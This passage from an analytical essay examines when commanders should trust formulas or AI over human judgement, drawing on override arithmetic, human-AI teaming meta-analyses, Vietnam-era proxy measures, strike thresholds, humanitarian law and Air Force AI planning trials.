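| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

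The second column of figures helps explain why formulas do better than experts. A formula that imitates a judge contains no information the judge lacks, but it does better because it applies the same weights every time. People give different answers to the same facts on different days. In the earlier example of two supply routes, an officer who cares most about speed on Monday and about safety on Tuesday will switch plans, although neither route has changed. Formulas can also use weak clues that people overlook.

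Dawes concluded that people are good at deciding what to look for and at rating it, but bad at combining the ratings. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated several features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival. This suggests a division of work in which people choose and score the criteria and a formula adds up the scores, which differs from "machines quantify, people interpret".

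Two researchers applied the method to a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver. They asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The formula weighted the points equally, and the city adopted the bullet that scored highest, which was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury.

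Consistency still helps, but planning staffs also have to choose the weights with care, because the finding depends on the criteria not conflicting. If two criteria X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, so they rank most options in a similar order. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the two scores are uncorrelated. Once a staff has discarded every plan that is worse than another on all counts, the criteria do conflict among the plans that remain, as they did for the two supply routes.

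### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts, with high accuracy, whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who learns that the professor broke his leg that morning should ignore the formula. The injury will keep him at home, but broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind the formula.

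War produces many facts that justify overruling a formula. If a bridge on the direct supply route collapsed twenty minutes ago and the data store still shows it standing, an officer who has just heard the news should overrule the program's recommended plan. The officer can check this fact, the program doesn't have it, and it almost completely determines the answer. Most reasons for overruling a formula lack these three properties. A feeling that the enemy "seems nervous" is perhaps information the program doesn't have, but it lacks the other two properties.

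Grove and Meehl argue that using both a formula and expert judgement doesn't help when the two disagree about a particular case. A commander, for example, can't both attack and spare the same building. A staff therefore needs to know how often it is right when it overrides the formula.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and is right 90 times in 100. A reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 10% of its correct answers. The reviewer therefore corrects 6 of the 10 errors but overturns 9 of the 90 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 87%. Accuracy falls even though the reviewer is skilled enough to be six times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

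To find when review helps, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. Accuracy after review is a(1 − f) + h(1 − a). This is higher than *a* only if h(1 − a) is greater than fa, which gives the condition

f < h(1 − a)/a.

The limit on wrong overrides tightens quickly as the machine improves.

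| Machine's accuracy | Highest tolerable *f* if the reviewer fixes 60% of errors | Highest tolerable *f* if the reviewer fixes every error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 75% | 20% | 33% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 95% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

For a yes-or-no question, the condition means that more than half of overrides must be right. In the example, only 6 of 15 are. Someone who overrules the machine only for broken legs can easily meet the condition while missing most of the machine's errors. If the machine is 95% accurate, and a reviewer corrects just 10% of its errors and overturns one in a thousand of its correct answers, then over 1,000 cases the reviewer will correct five errors and introduce about one.

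Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but commanders may consider some worse than others. Suppose the 100 answers are all recommendations to strike. The first reviewer prevents 6 wrong strikes and blocks 9 correct ones. That is worth doing if a wrong strike, which may kill civilians, is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed opportunity. In general, if a wrong strike is *k* times as bad, the limit on *f* becomes *k* times as high. This is a strong argument for human approval of strikes even where it lowers accuracy, but it does not support letting a reviewer add targets that the machine rejected.

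The machine's accuracy also varies. The same reviewer raises accuracy whenever the machine is right less than about 86% of the time, and the detectors described earlier fell far below that in bad weather or with an unfamiliar sensor. Suppose a machine is 90% accurate on four days in five and 60% accurate on the fifth, when the weather is bad. Its overall accuracy is 84%. This rises to 85.2% if the reviewer checks every case, and to 87.6% if the reviewer checks only the bad-weather cases. The example assumes that the reviewer is as accurate in bad weather as in good, which is optimistic, but checking only the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong can still improve accuracy more than checking them all.

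### When experience deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two agreed on this even though Kahneman was known for showing how judgement goes wrong, and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, usually after considering a single option. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, because burning buildings give warning signs before they collapse and commanders soon see the results of their decisions. People who forecast political events many years ahead have neither reliable cues nor quick feedback.

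Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as an environment where good moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. They offer no study of war planning to support this claim, which addresses only the first condition. A poker player sees the outcome of thousands of hands, while a staff officer may help plan only a few major operations in a career. As Pfaff argued, even the outcome of a battle may not show whether the plan was good. Exercises provide more practice, but their feedback is only as good as the umpires' understanding of war or the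 simulation's model of it.

Expertise also varies within a single headquarters. A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite listed photo interpreters among the professions with real skill and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. This fits the conditions well, because photo interpreters can often find out soon afterwards whether they labelled a vehicle correctly, while analysts may never find out whether they were right about an enemy's intentions. Similarly, a logistics officer who has watched hundreds of convoys arrive early or late has better grounds for a hunch about the next convoy than about the enemy's reserves.

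Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for using a formula: confidence that it uses the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar past cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Ammunition use is easy to measure reliably, but at Kursk German use bore no relation to German numbers, which casts doubt on whether forecasts use the right variables. Detectors have plenty of similar past cases until the enemy changes its camouflage. A formula for predicting an enemy commander's next decision would meet almost none of the five conditions. The last condition is always the hardest to meet in war, because the enemy has every reason to make old data misleading.

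When the conditions for a formula aren't met, the expert is not necessarily any better. Intuition also fails in irregular environments, and formulas do best relative to people where cues are weak, because formulas use those cues consistently. Formulas also outperform people in very predictable settings, where people make mistakes through lapses of attention. Dawes's equal weights avoid two of the five conditions, since they need neither past cases nor a measurable outcome, only agreement on which factors matter and in which direction. For comparing plans, equal weights look more defensible than either a fitted formula or an unaided choice.

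Although their sympathies differ, Kahneman and Klein agree that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces judgement, watching its performance and any changes in the environment. This is a different task from reviewing each answer.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Most of the research so far compared people with formulas. More recent experiments measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences between these conditions as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

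| Performance of people with AI | *g* |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same comparison, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 |
| The same comparison, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

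AI helped people, but on average the better of the two, the person or the AI, would have done better alone than they did together. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and choosing is statistically significant. Military planning involves both drafting courses of action, which is a creative task, and choosing one from a finished list.

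Results differed most according to whether people or the AI performed better alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. In their example, the same experimental design produced opposite results in two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was 73% accurate, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the override condition is also the same in both. People must override correct AI answers at less than 37% of the rate at which they fix wrong ones. They stayed within that limit for birds and exceeded it for hotel reviews.

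These experiments are now old, and few involved language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human oversight of AI, notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies among them, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. But later work found the loss again. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

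The second figure comes from just 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier result is hard to dismiss. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had people and AI handle different parts of a task, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in those three. They treat this as an idea to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

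The best recent evidence for keeping people involved comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and in conversation with AI. People working alone got 55.5% right. With GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, they improved by an estimated 24 percentage points and beat the model. With a weaker model that scored 39%, they gained 16 points. They also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't simply copying. With GPT-4o, people moved from wrong to right on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

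Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not question it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. This matters because many military displays show a score or a ranked list and offer no way to discuss it. But the two groups did different tasks with different AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversation made the difference. Both language models are also far behind current ones, and the override condition implies that people can add less when the model is better.

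Expertise helps as well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two systems and then chose a final answer. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, and in 1.7% they dropped a right answer for a wrong suggestion. In 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that neither the people nor the AI had initially proposed. When people and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right.

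The organisers had written the questions so that people and AI would have different weaknesses, which favours teamwork. In the quick-response rounds, players could also silence an AI teammate that kept giving wrong answers, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so. Kahneman and Klein recommend this kind of supervision, and it was possible here because the players learned the right answer within moments. A staff that isn't told whether last week's targets were real can't supervise an AI this way.

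Combining human and AI judgements also doesn't require giving either the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of error. Pooling uses a person's opinion as one input to a rule, much as the electroshock scale used psychiatrists' impressions. Pooling could work for questions such as whether a wood hides an artillery battery, as long as the analysts and the software don't all rely on the same drone video.

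## Judgements that a calculation cannot settle

In all the experiments on people working with AI, the researchers knew the correct answers, such as which hotel reviews were fake, so they could count who was right. A headquarters seldom has correct answers to check its judgements against, and some of its questions have none even in principle. Suppose a well-calibrated detector flags a vehicle as a rocket launcher with a score of 0.9. The staff must still decide whether destroying launchers will help win the war, whether this vehicle resembles those in the test data, how much worse it would be to hit a school bus than to let a launcher escape, and who will be accountable for the decision. More data can help the staff judge the resemblance, but it helps much less with the other questions.

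### Whether the measure stands for what matters

Nobody can observe an enemy's will to fight, so armies rely on proxy measures, which are things they can count in place of what they want to know. In the Second World War, the front line on the map worked fairly well as a proxy because an army that kept advancing was usually winning. The US war in Vietnam had few front lines, so commanders counted other things, above all enemy dead.

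General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, used the body count to measure progress towards a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. The arithmetic was sound, but the strategy relied on the assumptions that the reported dead were enemy soldiers, that US forces could raise enemy losses at will, and that a shrinking enemy would give up.

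Officers had strong reasons to report high numbers of enemy dead because their superiors judged them by the count. In Operation Speedy Express, a six-month campaign in the Mekong Delta that began in December 1968, the US 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy killed but captured only 748 weapons. Anyone who compared those two figures at the time could have seen that something was wrong. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

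Honest body counts would not have made the strategy work, though. A review for the White House in 1969 concluded that the enemy chose the time and place of about three-quarters of the battles. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less when they became too heavy. The North Vietnamese leadership also tolerated far more deaths than American planners had expected. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed US Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% said the body count was often inflated and only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress.

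Officials also wanted to know who controlled the countryside, which led to a more sophisticated measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System. Starting in 1967, American district advisers scored some 12,000 hamlets every month from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. The average of a hamlet's scores became its grade. Officials then added up the population of all the hamlets graded A, B or C and reported the total as the number of people living in relative security.

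Averaging could hide poor security. A hamlet with an A on every development indicator and a D on every security indicator averaged between B and C, so it counted as relatively secure. Most advisers were also responsible for dozens of hamlets, could not visit them all and depended on interpreters and local officials.

The reported share was about two-thirds just before the Tet offensive of January 1968, when communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities. It fell to about 60% afterwards and had passed 90% by the early 1970s. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion with tanks and artillery. The high figure may have been a roughly accurate measure of guerrilla control of villages, but it was little evidence of whether the South Vietnamese army could stop an armoured division.

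In 1970 the designers replaced the advisers' grades with more than a hundred factual questions, and a computer combined the answers by a formula that the advisers did not know. This made the grades harder to fudge. The computer calculated a score between 1 and 5 and printed it rounded to a whole number, and air planners used the printed grades as one guide to where to bomb. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, compares hamlets just above and just below the rounding points, which were nearly identical on the ground. Those rounded to the worse grade received more bombing, which strengthened the insurgency there and so reduced the security that the grade was supposed to track. The data were still useful, and the study itself depends on them, but planners did harm by treating a printed grade as a reason to attack.

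A similar argument is now under way about Iran. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February. The total reached 13,000 within a month. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

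In one respect the target count is a worse proxy than the body count, because enemy deaths are at least an effect on the enemy, while a strike total mostly measures the attacker's own activity. But the case against AI here is weaker than the case against relying on strike counts. The war is good evidence that a high rate of strikes does not guarantee a strategic result. It is much harder to establish whether the software led anyone to believe that it would, because leaders can make that mistake without AI. American commanders were running out of targets in Korea seventy years before Maven, and former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

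Peter Layton makes the stronger claim that software steers armies towards attrition. In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argues that AI can model the destruction of people and equipment but not the surprise that makes an enemy commander lose his nerve. He suggests that Ukraine's Delta system may have contributed to the shift to static fighting there in 2023, though he calls this "conceivable, but unprovable", and minefields and drones seem enough to explain the shift.

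His example from Gaza is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a theory about how machines think. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its offensive, and Layton writes that ordinary fighters, who were easy to locate, soon crowded out senior commanders on the target lists. If a system lists targets in the order it finds them, and crews attack them in that order, the easiest to find will be attacked first, whether or not they matter.

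### Whether the case resembles the data

The cases a model is used on may differ from those it was trained on, which engineers call a distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It may do badly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape and buildings look different. The covid-19 pandemic had the same effect on models of shopping and traffic in 2020, because people abruptly changed their habits.

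A shift can make a detector's alerts much less reliable even when the pictures look the same as before. Suppose a detector raises an alert for 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. Engineers test it on 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. It raises 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alerts are right. The army then uses it in an area with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles. There it raises 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only about 27% are right. The share falls because launchers are rarer in this area, even though the detector still flags the same percentages of launchers and other vehicles.

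Engineers can correct the scores if they know how rare launchers are, but that figure is an intelligence estimate and is often unreliable. Software can also warn users when an image looks unlike anything in the training data, but this warning does not help when familiar-looking objects are being used differently. White pickup trucks that carried fighters last month may be carrying families away from the fighting this month. Old data cause similar problems, and officials have blamed outdated intelligence, among other things, for the US strike on a girls' school in Minab.

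In war, much of the shift is deliberate. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Natural changes of scenery cause errors more or less at random, but an opponent looks for the errors that help him most, including ones the model makes with high confidence. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's observations published with a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, warns that enemy deception can quickly make training data obsolete. Opponents can also tamper with inputs in ways that operators often cannot see.

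Gathering more data doesn't always expose a deception. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to make it seem real. Each new report fitted the earlier ones, so German intelligence became more confident that the main landing would come near Calais. A program that combined those reports would probably have reached the same conclusion and given it a high confidence score.

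The analysts whom the Allies fooled were people, and human judgement has no built-in resistance to deception. Software that compares a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures may spot a plywood launcher sooner than an officer looking at a photograph. But an officer can ask what the enemy would like the staff to believe, then look for evidence that a deceiver would have found hard to fake. Few detectors do anything comparable, because a training set of labelled pictures contains no information about anyone's motives.

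Probasco and colleagues compare the uncertainty that no sensor can remove to a coin toss. Thousands of tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss. An enemy can create this kind of uncertainty deliberately. In rock, paper, scissors, no amount of study gives an opponent a long-run advantage over a player who chooses at random, and a commander with two equally good roads has a similar reason to be unpredictable. A forecast of 50% may then be the best available, and the staff's job is to find a plan that works whichever road the enemy takes.

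### How bad each kind of error would be

Even if the staff trusts the detector's probability, it still needs a rule for when to strike. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Let C_false be the loss from striking something that is not a launcher, and C_miss the loss from leaving a real launcher alone. Assume that correct decisions carry no loss.

If the commander strikes, the vehicle is something else with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the commander holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Striking is better when

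(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for striking is a probability of 0.9. Ten strikes at exactly that probability will on average hit nine launchers and one other vehicle, and the harm of the one mistake cancels the benefit of the nine successes.

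| How many times worse a false strike is than a miss | Probability needed to strike |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

A machine may supply *p*, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. How bad each kind of error would be depends on the circumstances and on how much the decision maker values the lives in the vehicle, the lives that the launcher threatens, and the campaign. A false alarm in an empty desert wastes a missile, while the same false alarm beside a hospital may kill dozens of people, so the same detector score can justify a strike in the desert and rule one out beside the hospital.

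By the same formula, anyone who sets a threshold *t* has implicitly judged a false strike to be t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. The ICRC gives an example of the advice that newer systems might produce: 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, with a recommendation to hit it with artillery. That recommendation makes sense only if a false strike is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a miss. The display doesn't show this figure, and an engineer may have chosen it while tuning the software for a demonstration.

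Bad calibration does the most damage here. If wrongly striking is judged nine times as harmful as wrongly holding fire, a strike requires at least 90% confidence. The program in the Air Force test reported 90% confidence, which would just meet that threshold, but it was right only about 25% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected harm would be 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 for striking and 0.25 for holding fire, a 27-fold difference.

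Commanders can usually also wait and look again. If the ratio is again nine and the probability is 0.9, striking at once and giving up both have an expected loss of 0.9 (in units of one missed launcher). If a second look would settle the matter but give a real launcher a 20% chance of escaping, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. At a probability of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.09 from striking at once and about 0.2 from waiting, so the commander should strike. Waiting is most useful near the threshold, where the decision is closest. US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties, which the ICRC cites, recommends "tactical patience" for this kind of reason. A system that the army bought for its speed may instead push crews to act without waiting.

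The rule adds up harm one case at a time, although a tenth wrong strike in a week may do more political damage than the first. It also requires the harm of a wrong strike and the harm of holding back to be measured on one scale, and many people doubt that any such scale exists for a child's life and a rocket launcher. Even they must decide whether to strike, and a staff that strikes at 0.8 but never at 0.7 behaves as if it had a scale.

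### Whether the costs can be fixed in advance

Armed forces already have written rules about much of the harm a strike might cause, so a person may not have to weigh it afresh each time. They keep lists of hospitals and mosques that crews must not attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the former Pentagon analyst Marc Garlasco, a strike that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. When rules are written in peacetime, lawyers can review them, everyone applies the same ones, and nobody has to set them under fire. The research on formulas and experts also supports using rules, since people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

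The Iraq rule determined who had to approve a strike, not whether 29 deaths were acceptable for a given target or 31 were too many. Somebody also had to choose the threshold of 30. Setting a number in advance moves the judgement to an earlier date and usually to a more senior person, which may well be an improvement, but the officer on duty must then judge whether the rule was meant for the case in front of him.

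A more ambitious approach is to infer from past decisions how bad commanders consider each kind of error. Suppose records show that commanders approved most strikes with a machine score above 0.8 and refused most of those below. A program could infer that they considered a false strike four times as bad as a miss. But they may also have watched drone video, and approved a strike only when the video had raised their own estimate to 0.95. In that case they considered a false strike 19 times as bad as a miss, and a program that used a ratio of four would strike far too readily. Decisions depend on both values and beliefs, which are hard to separate without a record of the beliefs.

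Past decisions can also be bad ones. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which Neil Davison of the Red Cross gave the example of attacking men of a certain age because they carry weapons in a certain area. This is not a lawful basis for an attack, and a program that learned the pattern would repeat the unlawful practice faster. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on the same panel, would let software calculate things like safety and mission effectiveness but leave the trade-off between them to the commander. That division seems right for rare and grave decisions. For routine ones, such as how much fuel to hold in reserve, a trade-off written into the software, or even learned from past decisions, is probably good enough, provided that someone can see and change it.

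### What the law requires of the person who decides

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight, adds requirements that a cost ratio doesn't capture. The main text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as customary law. Three of them govern attacks:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
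- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to break the other rules.

Software can help with distinction by finding tanks, but identifying a tank does not settle whether attacking it is lawful. A tank whose crew is surrendering is no longer a target, and a man with a rifle may be a policeman. Davison told the 2023 panel that an algorithm's output is only ever a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. The body count was also a proxy, and the danger in both cases is that busy people will mistake the proxy for what it stands for.

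Some of these errors come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. A system that identifies threats from the way people move must rely on an assumption about what normal movement looks like. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), points out that such a system may flag a disabled civilian who walks differently or uses an assistive device. If the soldier reviewing the alert shares the assumption, the review won't correct the error.

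Proportionality is even harder to calculate. Suppose planners expect an attack on a bridge to kill five civilians. Armed forces have methods for estimating this from the type of weapon, the buildings nearby and the time of day. Whether five deaths are excessive depends on the military advantage the attack would bring. That advantage is large if an enemy column must cross the bridge tonight to reach a surrounded battalion, but there may be almost none if the column crossed yesterday. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify, and states have never agreed on a number. International judges have instead asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

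For these reasons, many lawyers hold that a person has to make the evaluation. The ICRC says that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks may consider a system's output, but that technical indicators can never replace their judgement. Relying only on one system's output would probably not meet the duty to assess the available information. The protocol's wording supports this reading, since it addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Davison went further and asked whether the law in effect sets a speed limit, because a person needs time to apply it.

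Lawyers on the other side agree that legal duties fall on people, but dispute how close to the attack a person's judgement must come. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that people could set conservative limits on civilian harm before a mission, even for an autonomous weapon, and adjust them as the battle changed. A more modest argument covers only decision support. The law obliges commanders to take all feasible precautions and to use the information available to them, and software can search more of that information than a tired officer can. If a tool would have shown that a building had become a school, failing to use it might itself be a lapse. Despite her criticism, Greipl also thinks such systems could help protect civilians.

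I find no conflict between these positions on most decisions, —

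## Tests of AI-drafted plans against human staffs

The US armed forces have run several trials that compare AI-drafted plans with officers' work. The best known belong to an Air Force series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In September 2025 a general said that AI tools had written attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not work. In January 2026 the Air Force announced that its best AI tool had made far fewer errors than people in DASH-3, a separate experiment with a different task, so this result does not revise the general's account.

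### The Air Force's DASH experiments

DASH-2 ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one military team watched battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, and then built software to help the managers choose the best available weapon for each target. In the final test, crews with the software competed against crews without it. According to Breaking Defense, Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per course of action, taking 0.8 seconds compared with 320 seconds for people.

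The 400-fold ratio covers only the drafting, and Claude added that a person would still have to make sure the plans were viable. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the software's ten drafts, the whole set takes just over 20 minutes. The software's speed advantage per plan then falls to less than threefold, even if the crew's own plans need no further check. Two minutes may also be too short to catch mistakes like the mismatch between sensor and weather mentioned earlier. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude blamed such mistakes on the two-week schedule, which left developers no time to build in enough checks.

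The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more positive than Claude's but compatible with it. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which still allows for errors, since people also draw up plans that don't work. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. For one tool, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 options would be invalid. Software can therefore leave people far more errors to find, even if its error rate is no higher than theirs.

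DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports the Air Force's results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for each target | Plan responses to varied problems, such as a damaged air base or a drifting warship |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
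| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| Workable plans from people | No figure given | 48% |
| Workable plans from software | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

People did badly in DASH-3 partly because the Air Force had designed the test to be difficult for them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained that the crews knew air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews had an hour and were deliberately put under pressure. They were given about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents and often forgot the details. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in that briefing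 and rewritten the text so that its software could read it.

The two results are consistent, since people did about as well as hastily built software on a narrow task close to their normal work, but much worse than one carefully prepared tool on broad, unfamiliar problems. DASH-3 is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described, because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather and staff had to add it by hand as events such as airfield closures. The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human plans in general. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The published accounts don't say how many plans the Air Force scored, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

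If the 97% holds up, then by the override condition a reviewer who catches 60% of the bad plans lowers accuracy if he rejects more than about 1.9% of the good ones. A strict reviewer is still useful, even if he rejects many workable plans, because a staff with ten drafts needs only one or two. Rejecting a good draft does little harm while others remain, but letting a bad one through may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. Neither experiment's published results show how many bad drafts the operators caught.

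Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The Air Force has continued the series with experiments in May and July 2026.

### Mission analysis at the Army's staff college

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial of an earlier planning step at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the usual methods in about five hours. Two others used AI agents on a Palantir platform and finished in two hours, including one spent setting up the agents. That is about 4 person-hours instead of 70. One agent listed tasks, constraints and risks, a second analysed the enemy and the terrain, a third combined their work into a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth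 wrote the briefing. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

Thad Weist, an instructor, and Skyler Kepley, a student, rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, where 100% would be an exact match. The figure rose to 90% without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams. The intelligence section scored 30% because the agent could describe enemy positions and obstacles but couldn't draw them. The AI briefing also lacked some risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attributed to gaps in their instructions.

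They found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. But if only an exact match with the students' work earns the top score, the AI loses marks for improving on it, and the scoring doesn't reveal what both teams missed.

Finding shared omissions requires a separate list of what a good analysis should contain. For *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), planning experts wrote such lists for ten fictional crises, with 1,257 items in all. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, some contradictory. The researchers tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Overall, the models' briefs included 58% of the required points stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that a planner would have to infer.

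About 60% of the failures were omissions. In a crisis over Cuba, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and elsewhere called for the release of evidence of killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Each brief also contained three to five errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Models did best at stating the limits on an operation (72%) and worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%).

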